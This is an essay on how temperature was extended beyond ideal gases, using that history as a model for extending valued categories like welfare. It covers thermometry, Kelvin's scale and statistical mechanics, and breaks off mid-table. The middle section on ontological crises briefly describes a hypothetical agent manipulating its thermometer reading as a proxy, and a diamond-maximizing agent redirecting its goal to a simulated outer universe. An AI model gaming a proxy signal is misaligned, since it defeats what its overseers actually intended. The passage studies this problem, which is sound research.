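# Extending temperature beyond ideal gases, and what it shows about extending valued categories such as welfare

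## Why temperature is a test case for stretching a valued category

Temperature is what a thermometer measures. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the one with the higher temperature to the one with the lower, until the two temperatures are equal. People formed the concept in the seventeenth century, after the first crude thermometers. Physicists later redefined it, first in terms of the motion of molecules and then in terms of entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system can have. The entropy definition applies to things that the earlier ones did not cover. Physicists now speak of the temperature of things that have almost nothing in common at the smallest scale, including a gas, a crystal, the radiation that fills apparently empty space, and the atomic nuclei in a magnetized solid.

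A similar problem comes up with values. A valued category is a kind of thing that somebody cares about, such as welfare, pain or persons. People describe what they care about using a picture of the world that changes as they learn more. It may then be unclear whether the old category still applies, or whether it covers unfamiliar cases like an octopus or a computer program. Temperature is a good comparison because the physics is exact enough to check each step in stretching the category.

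### A box of gas

An exact description of N gas molecules in a sealed box needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum (its mass times its velocity), so 6N numbers in all. This list is the gas's microstate. Nobody has ever written one down for a real box of gas. People instead record a macrostate, a description by a few large-scale quantities such as volume, pressure and energy.

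The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains that each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate. The pressure therefore cannot change while every molecule stays as it was. But the microstate can change while every large-scale quantity stays the same, as when two molecules swap positions and momenta.

A coarse-graining is a map that sends many fine-grained states to one coarse state. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used one in 1877. He divided the possible positions and momenta of a single molecule into cells and treated molecules in the same cell as alike, so that only the number of molecules in each cell mattered. A toy version has four molecules and two cells, the left and right halves of a box. There are 16 ways to place the molecules. Six put two molecules on each side, and only one puts all four on the left.

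Even for a gas, someone has to choose the grid, and so decide which differences to ignore. Boltzmann's argument works only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes, and it fails if the cells are shrunk towards zero size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the proposed justifications for the grid is entirely satisfactory.

Temperature enters through the ideal gas law. An ideal gas is one whose molecules are tiny compared with the gaps between them and exert no forces on each other except when they collide. For such a gas

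PV = NkT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus about 273) and k a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant, equal to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

UCF Pressbooks' *Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed* derives the molecular side of this in a few steps. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall head-on at speed v_x bounces back with its momentum reversed, which gives the wall a push of 2mv_x. In a box of length l the molecule comes back to the same wall after a time 2l/v_x. Dividing the first by the second gives an average force of mv_x²/l. Now add up the forces from all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall to get the pressure. The molecules favour no direction, so the average of v_x² is a third of the average of the full squared speed v². The result is

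PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩

with the angle brackets standing for an average over the molecules. This is mechanics and nothing else, and temperature does not occur in it. It comes in only when one sets the right-hand side equal to NkT, which gives

½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT.

The left side is the average translational kinetic energy of a molecule, the energy it has from moving from place to place. At room temperature, 20 °C (293 K), this is 6.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at 511 metres per second. The right side does not depend on what the gas is made of, so helium and xenon at the same temperature have the same average energy per molecule. Xenon atoms are much heavier, however, so at 20 °C their typical speed is about 236 metres per second, compared with about 1,350 for helium atoms.

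That equation connects two separate bodies of knowledge, one about molecules and the other about thermometers. They fit so well that it was natural to conclude that temperature simply is mean kinetic energy. A 1921 physical chemistry textbook still gave this as the kinetic definition of temperature.

### Where the molecular definition runs out

The derivation needs molecules in free flight, but physicists also assign temperatures to solids, plasmas, radiation and nuclear spins. In a solid, the molecules sit in a lattice and can only vibrate about their places. In a plasma, heat has broken the molecules apart. Radiation has no molecules, so it has no mean kinetic energy per molecule. In the case of nuclear spins, the nuclei of some atoms behave like tiny magnets, and the relevant energy depends on which way they point in a magnetic field, not on how they move through space.

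*Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (Norsen, 2010) quotes an 1892 encyclopedia that dismissed the phrase "temperature of space" as meaningless: "Only where matter is can a true temperature exist." Within a few decades, physicists were routinely assigning temperatures to radiation. They could do this because defining temperature through entropy gives the same (3/2)kT result for an ideal gas and also works where there are no moving molecules.

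Philosophers call the general pattern multiple realization, in which different lower-level properties constitute one higher-level property in different systems. The idea became prominent in the philosophy of mind, and its stock example is pain. In 1967 Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ a good deal. Putnam added androids and Martians, but these hypothetical cases show only that a property *could* have many realizers (multiple realizability), not that it does. Temperature is the favourite actual case from physics, although philosophers dispute what it proves about minds.

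People care about pain, so if an octopus's pain consists of something quite different from a human's, we can ask whether it matters in the same way, as well as whether it is the same mental state. For temperature in a gas and in a beam of light, we can ask only whether it is the same property.

### An agent that learns better physics

What people value, and what they can value, depends on the concepts they currently use to understand the world. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues (2023) conclude that an artificial system has to match people's concepts before it can match their values. The same dependence also creates a problem for a single agent when its concepts change.

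An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of states and entities it uses to make predictions and assign value. Its utility function assigns a number to each state according to how good that state is for the agent's goals. If the agent replaces its world model but its utility function still refers to the old one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and his opening example is about temperature.

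Suppose that programmers want a machine to hold a room at 20 °C. The machine's world model is classical physics, in which atoms are small bodies with definite positions and velocities. The programmers write a utility function that calculates the average kinetic energy of the atoms in the room from their velocities, converts it into a temperature with the (3/2)kT formula and gives a state a higher score the closer it is to 293 K. This works until the machine learns quantum physics, which predicts better, and adopts it as its model. In the quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may contain no reference to them. The utility function then has no atomic velocities to take as input. The room is as warm as before, but the machine cannot score any state of it and so has no basis for choosing between turning the heating up and turning it down.

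The agent still needs a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that it can apply the old utility function. De Blanc proposes a way to build such a map for small models, by making each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He also considers the shortcut of defining the goal by the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. For the room, this would mean rewarding the machine for its thermometer reading. De Blanc rejects the shortcut because the programmers care about the room, and the reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate, for example by warming the thermometer's bulb, which is easier than warming the air.

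An agent that doesn't revise a valued category when its physics changes can behave oddly. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* imagines a machine built to make as much diamond as possible by people who know about atoms but not nuclei. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they let the machine consider only universes in which atoms are the basic constituents. When the machine finds evidence for nuclear physics, it keeps its goal unchanged. The simplest hypothesis still open to it is that a gigantic computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding it the results, so it tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the simulation. A human who valued diamond would just say that carbon turns out to be whatever has six protons in its nucleus. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats writing a general rule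 for it as an open problem.

In the case of the room the common-sense step looks safe, and there is a partial explanation of why. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a hidden variable in one model must be recoverable from any other model that makes the same predictions about some set of observations. They require that each model's hidden variables fully account for the correlations between the parts observed. Recovery is then guaranteed if the variable meets two conditions:

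- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, the parts are statistically independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** each part on its own is enough to determine the variable.

Their standard example is a gas in thermal equilibrium (no net flow of heat between its regions), cut into well-separated chunks. Any one chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk carry no information about the others. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that without further assumptions no other kind of variable has the guarantee. Their results still hold when the conditions are met with small errors.

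So a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the chunks must contain the temperature in some form, even if nothing in it is labelled "temperature". But the theorem does not show where in the new model the temperature is, and it applies only where the two models agree about the observations. It is far from obvious that welfare meets either condition. An equilibrium gas is about as uniform as anything in nature, which is largely why its temperature carries over so well to the new model.

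### Three questions

Saying that temperature is "the same thing" in a gas and in radiation, or that welfare is the same thing in a person and in an octopus, conflates three questions that can have different answers.

In 1962 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend denied that the concept of temperature had kept its meaning. He argued that the older concept came with a strict law that heat never flows from a colder body to a hotter one, whereas the statistical account allows rare fluctuations in which it does, so the two concepts are incommensurable. Norsen replies that this is a disagreement about the law, and that even stating it requires using the same concept of temperature on both sides. He holds that Feyerabend has mistaken a concept's definition for its meaning, which is the property itself, including whatever nobody has yet found out about it. His best evidence is the long dispute over whether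 heat was a fluid or a form of motion. The two camps could have that dispute only because they agreed on how hot any given object was and on how to find out.

That argument is persuasive for the step from thermometers to molecules but weaker for radiation. The encyclopedia of 1892 used "temperature" in its ordinary sense and held that empty space could not have one. Norsen describes the later extension as a discovery that radiation had had a temperature all along. That may well be right, but anyone who thinks the concept changed at that point will not accept the description.

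**Can anyone still measure it?** People had precise thermometers well before they could say with confidence what a thermometer measures. A concept can also be extended to places where the old instruments may not work well. The 1892 encyclopedia pointed out that a thermometer in space would give a reading that depended on how well it turned incoming radiation into heat, and that one transparent to all radiation would not respond at all. Instruments can also correct the sensations they were built to track. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer.

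Physics has no counterpart to the question of whether the thing that people valued is still there. Someone who wants a room at 20 °C usually wants to be comfortable, and the discovery of quantum mechanics didn't make the room less comfortable, so nothing of value was lost. The same person has no reason to care about the temperature of the nuclear spins in a crystal, even though physicists correctly apply the word to them. A concept can therefore extend to a new case even when the reasons for caring about the old cases don't apply to it.

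Harder cases arise when a better model splits what had looked like a single thing. After the diamond-making machine learns about neutrons, it has to deal with carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Nuclear physics doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. *Ontology identification* compares this with people who have always valued persons and then learn that minds consist of parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Even if everyone accepted a complete account of the chimpanzee's brain and abilities, people would still have to decide how much to care about a creature that has empathy and can plan but lacks recursive language. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of brain regions would already contain an answer to that question.

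## From thermometer readings to an absolute scale

Instrument makers and natural philosophers were extending the concept of temperature long before anyone connected it with molecules. They could not define a body's temperature as whatever a thermometer read, because different thermometers gave different readings and each worked only within a limited range.

A seventeenth-century thermometer was a glass tube holding air or a liquid, which expanded as it warmed. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked the degrees by a standard of his own, "without any agreement or reference to one another". As the University of Virginia's *Heat I* points out, air-filled thermometers were also barometers, because the air in them responded to atmospheric pressure as well as to warmth.

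To make two thermometers comparable, their makers needed fixed points, things that are always at the same temperature. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang collected the early proposals in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, list them by date. They include melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, blood heat and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. Nobody could check these points with a numbered thermometer, because its numbers already depended on fixed points. But people could use a thermoscope, which shows only which of two things is hotter, to check whether a cellar was warmer in August than in January.

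Even boiling water was an unreliable fixed point. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Ordinary water boils near 100 °C because it contains air and its vessel is slightly dirty or rough. Henry Cavendish recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam, which stays close to 100 °C even when the water below it is several degrees hotter. But this works only because ordinary air is dusty. Around 1880, John Aitken found that without dust, steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature and remain steam. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* quotes Chang's conclusion that where good fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured".

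### Thermometers that agree only at the ends

Suppose a maker marks 0 on each of three thermometers in melting ice and 100 in steam, and divides the space between the marks evenly. One contains mercury, one alcohol and one water. Placed together in a series of baths, they give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
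| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three agree at 0 and 100 because the maker set them to. Between those points, a mercury thermometer gives the true temperature only if mercury expands evenly as the temperature rises. Testing that would require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. People infer a quantity they cannot observe from one they can, using a law they cannot test without observing both.

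De Luc tried to get round the problem in 1772 by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on his scale of 80 degrees from ice to boiling. According to the figures in NYU's notes, his mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while olive oil read 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He used other proportions to check the rest of the range. A calculated change of 5 degrees moved the mercury by 5.3 degrees near boiling and by 4.6 near freezing.

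The method depends on distinguishing the quantity of heat in a body from its temperature, which was then quite a new idea. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, credits the distinction mainly to the chemist Joseph Black, who drew it in the mid-eighteenth century. De Luc assumed that raising water by 5 degrees takes the same quantity of heat whatever its starting temperature. His successors doubted this, but their theories led them to opposite conclusions. John Dalton thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, that bodies store. He noticed that hot and cold water shrink a little when mixed, and inferred that the mixture can store less caloric and must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, using another version of the caloric theory, argued that the mixture must be colder than De Luc had calculated.

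In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they should whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and mercury in another read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, up to about 340 °C. Regnault chose air, using hardly any theory of heat. But his test only shows that thermometers of one type agree, and they could all be wrong. When he compared a thermometer filled with air to one filled with a sulphur compound, their readings differed by almost 3 degrees near 320 °C.

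### Where mercury freezes

In the 1730s and 1740s the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F in Siberia, on days so cold that birds dropped out of the air. The reading was wrong because his mercury had frozen, and mercury shrinks when it freezes. In the winter of 1759–60 Joseph Adam Braun deliberately froze mercury in St Petersburg, using a mixture of nitric acid and snow. The best thermometer of the time therefore had a lower limit, and the obvious question was what temperature that was.

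Thomas Hutchins measured the freezing point of mercury at Fort Albany in North America in 1781–82, using an experiment that Cavendish had designed. He put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. When the outer mercury began to freeze, the mercury in the bulb was still liquid, so the thermometer still worked. It read −40 °F (−40 °C). The result depended on mercury contracting evenly down to its freezing point, and Hutchins had no independent instrument to check this.

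In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared several kinds of thermometer at low temperatures. He used a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled, and first checked it against an air thermometer in a very cold paste made with dry ice. The thermocouple put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that.

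According to NYU's notes, Chang uses cases like this to distinguish three kinds of conceptual extension. *Semantic extension* gives a concept meaning in a new range of cases. *Operational extension* does this by specifying operations whose results must hold if the concept has that meaning. *Metrological extension* also supplies a way to measure. People could make sense of "colder than frozen mercury" before they had an instrument that worked at such temperatures, because they could still ask which of two very cold things would cool the other.

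He proposes two tests for a new measuring standard. *Conformity* requires it to agree with whatever the concept already means in the new range. *Overlap* requires it to agree with the old standard wherever both work. Alcohol thermometers could be put to both tests around −40 °C, because alcohol and mercury thermometers both worked just above mercury's freezing point, and the alcohol kept falling as it got colder.

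### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

Mercury boils at 675 °F (357 °C), far below the temperature of a pottery kiln. In 1782 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood presented a kiln thermometer to the Royal Society that relied on clay shrinking as it is fired. He put a clay cylinder, half an inch across, into the kiln, let it cool and slid it along a tapering channel until it stuck. According to Chaldecott, in *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)*, the channel was 12 inches long and narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inches, with a mark every twentieth of an inch. That made 240 degrees, each equal to a shrinkage of 1/1200 of an inch.

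A potter could use this scale to check whether two firings had been equally hot without knowing how its degrees corresponded to those on other scales. *Degrees Wedgwood* (Embleton, 2023) records that Wedgwood used it in his own factory and reported that he was satisfied. But he also wanted to convert its degrees to Fahrenheit, so he needed something that worked in both ranges. He chose a block of silver, which expands when heated, and measured it in a separate gauge.

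The silver moved 8 divisions between spring water at 50 °F and boiling water at 212 °F, or 20.25 °F per division. It moved 27.5 divisions between spring water and boiling mercury. Wedgwood took mercury to boil at 600 °F, as most people then did, which gave 20 °F per division. The two results matched so well that he treated silver's expansion as uniform. With the correct boiling point, he would have got nearly 23 °F per division and might have become suspicious. He then heated the silver and clay gauges together in an oven, compared their readings, and concluded that one degree Wedgwood equals 130 °F, with zero at about 1,077 °F.

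| Melting point | Degrees Wedgwood | Wedgwood's conversion (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass | 21 | 3,807 | 1,706–1,913 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | about 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | about 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 2,100–2,190 |

These numbers are far too high. The surface of the Sun is at about 9,800 °F, and Wedgwood's scale puts the melting point of cast iron well above that. Chaldecott gives two reasons. Clay does not shrink evenly as the temperature rises, and it keeps shrinking while it stays hot, so a long firing can look like a hotter one. Wedgwood had looked for an effect of time. He dropped clay pieces into a red-hot crucible one by one over forty minutes, took them all out together and concluded that three minutes was enough for the full shrinkage. But he couldn't hold a furnace at a steady temperature for long enough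 to see the slow change.

Wedgwood's critics did not have the modern values either. They used other methods, such as measuring how much ice a hot object melted, how long it took to cool, or how far a platinum bar expanded. Each method assumed that a law that held at low temperatures also held in a furnace. Chang argues that these methods were all as poorly founded as Wedgwood's clay, and that their main advantage was that they agreed with each other. The agreement was loose, with results for the melting point of silver ranging from 1,000 to 2,233 °F, but even the highest was less than half of Wedgwood's figure.

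One of Wedgwood's mistakes could be caught without any numbers. In his list copper melts at a lower temperature than silver, but anyone who heats the two metals together will see the silver melt first. This is a failure of conformity, because "hotter" already had a clear enough meaning inside a furnace to put the two metals in order. Wedgwood's own best trial had put copper above silver, at 32 or 33 degrees, but he replaced that value with 27, which was obtained at the London Mint.

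### Ways of building a longer scale

In Chang's classification of the strategies people used, the clay scale without silver was a *disconnected extension*. It covered a new range that didn't overlap the old scale, so the two couldn't be tested against each other. Adding silver made it a *patch*, which joins two scales by means of a third. The patch was sound only if mercury, silver and clay all behaved regularly where they met, and Chang compares it to a bridge of "three twisted planks" held by a few nails.

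Another strategy is to look for a *whole-range standard*, a single material that can measure temperature across the full range. Alcohol was a candidate at the cold end because it stays liquid well below the freezing point of mercury, but its readings agree poorly with those of mercury and air in the range they share. Platinum was a candidate at the hot end, but only up to about 3,200 °F, where it melts.

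*Leapfrogging* means establishing a law where there are good thermometers and assuming that it also holds where there are none. Hutchins did this with the contraction of mercury, and the makers of metal pyrometers (thermometers for furnaces) did it with thermal expansion. It is the easiest strategy and often the only one available, but evidence from the old range cannot show that the law holds in the new one. *Theoretical unification* uses a theory to explain why several different instruments should all respond to the same quantity, which gives a reason to trust each of them. This would be better than leapfrogging, but Wedgwood's contemporaries had no theory good enough to do this.

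Instead, they had *mutual grounding*, in which several doubtful standards support each other. This looks circular, since people trust platinum because it agrees with the ice method, and the ice method because it agrees with platinum. Chang accepts the circularity and treats agreement as a guide for improving a concept rather than as proof. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never take it into dry dock.

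Pouillet's results together were better evidence than any one of them alone, because there is no obvious reason for thermometers based on the expansion of alcohol, the expansion of air and the current in a thermocouple to be wrong by the same amount. But his instruments agreed with each other more closely than with the modern value for the freezing point of mercury, which is about −38.8 °C.

### Bridgman's warning and two replies

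The American physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it. A surveyor measures the length of a field with a rod, and an astronomer measures the distance to a star with light. For Bridgman these are two concepts, and strictly they should have two names. By the same reasoning, Wedgwood's clay pieces measured a quantity of their own, and he was wrong to translate it into Fahrenheit at all.

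The warning is useful. A new method makes it easy to apply an old word where nobody has checked that it belongs, which can produce figures like 17,977 °F. Chang keeps part of the warning as an ideal, which is that scientists should look for an independent way to measure a concept wherever they use it.

But Chang rejects the theory of meaning behind it, because it cannot explain why Wedgwood wanted a translation. Wedgwood and his critics all assumed that a kiln has more of the same thing that a warm bath has. They relied on simple causal beliefs, such as that more heating makes a thing hotter. These beliefs held in both the kiln and the bath, and they gave "temperature" a meaning in the kiln before anyone could measure it there. On Chang's view, how people measure a thing is only one part of how they use the word for it. He adds that if a concept had no meaning in a new instrument's range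 apart from that instrument, nobody could ask whether the instrument was right. This reply works well for temperature because many causal links join the kiln to the bath. It would help less with a concept that has fewer such links, as may be true of welfare.

McCaskey (2020), in *History of 'temperature'*, published in *Annals of Science*, questions Chang's account. McCaskey complains that historians have treated temperature as a side issue in the history of thermometers or of heat, and have read modern ideas back into old texts. Chang describes a period before people could say with confidence what thermometers measured, but McCaskey replies that "there was never such a time". People said without hesitation that thermometers measured temperature, though what they meant by the word would not satisfy a modern physicist.

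The word "temperature" first referred to a combination of qualities, especially contrary ones such as hot and cold, which many people regarded as separate. McCaskey holds that the invention of the thermometer changed this concept very little, and that Fahrenheit's reliable instruments and Kelvin's work on units changed it much more. People also didn't need a thermometer to distinguish how hot a thing is from how hot it feels. Prehistoric potters judged the heat of their kilns by test pieces and by the colour of hot clay.

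The two histories conflict less than they seem to. People can be sure that a thermometer measures temperature without knowing whether a bath is at 50 degrees or 44. Most of Chang's book is about the difficulty of knowing which number is right. McCaskey's evidence counts more against Bridgman than against Chang, because if people had the concept of temperature before they had thermometers, the concept can't have consisted of operations with thermometers.

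### The zeroth law

Thermodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of heat and work, gave the concept of temperature a firmer basis. It begins with thermal equilibrium between bodies that can exchange heat. The *zeroth law* states that if A is in equilibrium with B, and B with C, then A is in equilibrium with C.

Logic alone does not guarantee this. Two iron nails can each attract the same magnet without attracting each other. But the law holds for heat, so each body at equilibrium belongs to exactly one class of bodies that would exchange no net heat with one another. A temperature is a label for such a class. The law also explains why thermometers are useful. If the same thermometer settles at the same mark in two baths, the baths are in equilibrium with each other, even if they never touch.

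An *empirical temperature* is any numbering that gives equal values to bodies in equilibrium with each other. The mercury and alcohol scales both qualify, and the zeroth law gives no reason to prefer either. A water thermometer is worse because water has the same volume at 0 °C as at about 8 °C, so it gives the same number to some bodies that are not in equilibrium. The zeroth law also doesn't determine which of two bodies is hotter. That depends on which way heat flows between them.

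It also applies regardless of what the bodies are made of. Anything that can exchange heat and reach equilibrium gets a label, which is why the concept could later be extended so far beyond gases.

### Kelvin's engine

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on mercury, air or any other particular substance. He found one in the theory of heat engines that Sadi Carnot had published in 1824. Carnot's engine is a cylinder with a piston, containing steam, air or some other working substance, and it repeats four steps:

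1. The substance expands in contact with a hot body and takes in heat Q₁.
2. It expands further with no heat going in or out, and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The piston compresses it in contact with the cold body, and it gives out heat Q₂.
4. The piston compresses it further with no heat going in or out, until it is back where it started.

The engine delivers work equal to Q₁ − Q₂. It is reversible if every step could also run backwards, which requires no friction and no heat flow between bodies at different temperatures.

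Carnot proved that no engine working between two given bodies can be more efficient than a reversible one. Suppose a reversible engine A takes 1,000 joules from an oven, turns 400 into work and passes 600 to a tub of melting ice, while an engine B takes 1,000 joules from the same oven, turns 500 into work and passes 500 to the ice. If B drives A backwards, A uses 400 of B's 500 joules of work to draw 600 joules out of the ice and return 1,000 to the oven. Overall, the oven has lost nothing, the ice has lost 100 joules and 100 joules of work are left over. The two engines would be turning heat from the ice into work with no other effect. The second law of thermodynamics forbids that, so B cannot exist.

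It follows that all reversible engines between the same two bodies have the same ratio of heats, whatever they contain. In 1854 Thomson used this ratio to define temperature:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Engine A therefore measures the oven's temperature without a thermometer in the oven. Melting ice is at 273 K, so the oven is at 1,000/600 × 273 K = 455 K, or 182 °C. The answer would be the same whether the engine ran on steam or air. The results are also consistent when one engine feeds another. If a second reversible engine took the 600 joules at the ice's temperature and passed 300 to something colder, that body would be at 273/2, or about 137 K. A single reversible engine running between the oven and the colder body would have to give the same result.

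The definition fixes only ratios, so physicists still had to choose one number. They assigned 273.16 to the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. Since 2019 they have instead set the size of the kelvin by fixing the value of Boltzmann's constant.

This was Thomson's second attempt. In 1848 he had proposed that each degree should be the drop in temperature that yields the same amount of work from a given amount of heat. That scale was also absolute, in that it did not depend on any substance, but it gave different numbers. According to NYU's notes, 200 °C on an air thermometer was about 180 on the 1848 scale. At the time, Thomson still assumed, as Carnot had, that heat passes through an engine undiminished. James Joule persuaded him that an engine turns some of the heat into work, and Thomson called the new definition "more convenient".

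Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson's definition still had to be connected to something measurable in a laboratory. An ideal gas thermometer would give his temperature exactly, but real gases are not quite ideal. Joule and Thomson measured the deviation by forcing gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, while most real gases cool slightly, and one can calculate a correction from the amount of cooling. The correction for air thermometers turned out to be small, about 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

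But Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they were trying to correct. In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier showed how to deal with this circularity. They assumed the air thermometer was roughly right, used it to calculate the correction, and recalibrated it. They could then repeat the process with the improved thermometer. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. It is acceptable if each round changes the readings less than the one before, and strictly, someone has to check this for every gas.

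### Order, intervals and ratios

By this point temperature had a scale that did not depend on any substance. Whether the scale describes temperature itself, or is only a convenient way of numbering it, is a separate question. The answer depends on which features of the numbers stand for something real. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several types of scale in 1946, of which three matter here:

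- On an *ordinal scale* only the order counts. A higher number means hotter, and the size of the gap means nothing.
- On an *interval scale* comparisons between gaps also count. The step from 10 to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees.
- On a *ratio scale* the numbers themselves have meaningful ratios, because zero is a natural zero. Celsius is not such a scale: 20 °C is twice 10 °C only until one converts them to 68 and 50 °F.

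A thermoscope can only rank temperatures. Sherry, in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), argues that Black's work around 1760 first made it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from instruments that measure quantities. He also thinks this history is a better guide than formal measurement theory to whether mental attributes are quantities.

Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ on which temperature intervals are equal, although each appears to measure intervals. The steps from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 75 degrees on a mercury thermometer are equal, but the same steps measure 22 and 26 degrees on an alcohol thermometer.

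Kelvin's scale looks like a ratio scale, and most people would say that 400 K really is twice as hot as 200 K. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature Have a Metric Structure?*, asks what justifies that claim. He uses "metric structure" to mean facts about how much hotter one thing is than another that hold whatever scale we use. Kelvin's definition doesn't assume any such facts. It takes ratios of energies, which are real, and stipulates that the numbers for temperature have the same ratios.

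The best argument for metric structure within thermodynamics comes from entropy. In that theory, the change in a body's entropy is the heat it absorbs divided by its temperature, added up over a reversible process:

ΔS = ∫ dQ/T

The result depends only on where the process starts and ends. This would not generally be true if we divided by the mercury reading instead. So perhaps Kelvin's numbers work because they match what temperature is really like.

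Skow answers with a rival scale, τ = −1/T. It puts all ordinary temperatures in the same order as Kelvin's. It also gives the same entropy if one multiplies the heat by −τ instead of dividing it by T, and multiplication is no less natural than division. But the two scales space temperatures differently. Temperatures of 200, 300 and 400 K are evenly spaced on Kelvin's scale, while on the rival scale they become −0.0050, −0.0033 and −0.0025, so the first gap is twice the second.

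The gas law doesn't show that Kelvin's scale is faithful either. According to PV = NkT, T doubles when a gas doubles its volume at constant pressure, but T is already the number on Kelvin's scale. We can conclude that the temperature itself has doubled only if we assume that the scale is faithful. Skow allows that the equations of thermodynamics are fairly simple in Kelvin's numbers, and counts this as a weak reason to favour Kelvin's scale.

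He concludes that temperature does have metric structure, but that only statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat through microstates, gives a strong reason to believe it. In that theory, temperature is the rate at which a body's energy changes with its entropy, and entropy comes from a count of microstates. Energy and entropy both have real ratios, so temperature does too. Calling T rather than 1/T the temperature is arguably still a choice, since the theory supplies both equally directly. That choice affects which gaps count as equal, but it only inverts the ratios, so two bodies whose values of T are in the ratio 2 to 1 have values of 1/T in the ratio 1 to 2.

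## Temperature in statistical mechanics

Kelvin's engine lets us assign a temperature to any body that can supply heat, but it doesn't explain how a hot body differs internally from a cold one. For gases, kinetic theory explains the difference by the average energy of the moving molecules. Statistical mechanics gives a more general explanation, which starts from the number of ways a body can hold its energy.

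Let W be the number of microstates a body could be in, given its energy, its volume and the number of its particles. Its entropy is

S = k ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant. The equation appears on Boltzmann's tombstone, although Norsen notes that Max Planck was the first to write it in this form. W is usually enormous. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics*, 10²³ particles with only two possible states each have 2 to the power 10²³ microstates between them. The logarithm turns this into a manageable number, roughly proportional to the number of particles. It also makes entropies add. If one body has W₁ microstates and another has W₂, the pair has W₁ × W₂, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

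The theory also needs the assumption that an isolated body that has settled down is equally likely to be in any of the microstates open to it. Steane (2026), in *Statistical thermal physics*, explains the main reason for believing this. In a space where each point stands for one complete list of the particles' positions and momenta, a region of points may stretch into thin spirals as the particles move, but Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics, shows that its volume never changes. So the motion doesn't tend to squeeze a system into one part of the space. Steane presents this as motivation for the assumption, not proof. The rest of the support comes from the theory's correct predictions.

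### Two bodies that share their energy

A small example shows how counting leads to temperature. An oscillator is anything that vibrates, such as an atom in a crystal, and in quantum mechanics it can gain or lose energy only in equal units. Suppose body A has three oscillators, body B has six, and they share nine units of energy, which can pass freely between them.

| Units in A | Ways for A | Units in B | Ways for B | Ways for the pair |
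|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 2,002 | 2,002 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1,287 | 3,861 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 792 | 4,752 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 462 | 4,620 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 252 | 3,780 |
| 5 | 21 | 4 | 126 | 2,646 |
| 6 | 28 | 3 | 56 | 1,568 |
| 7 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 756 |
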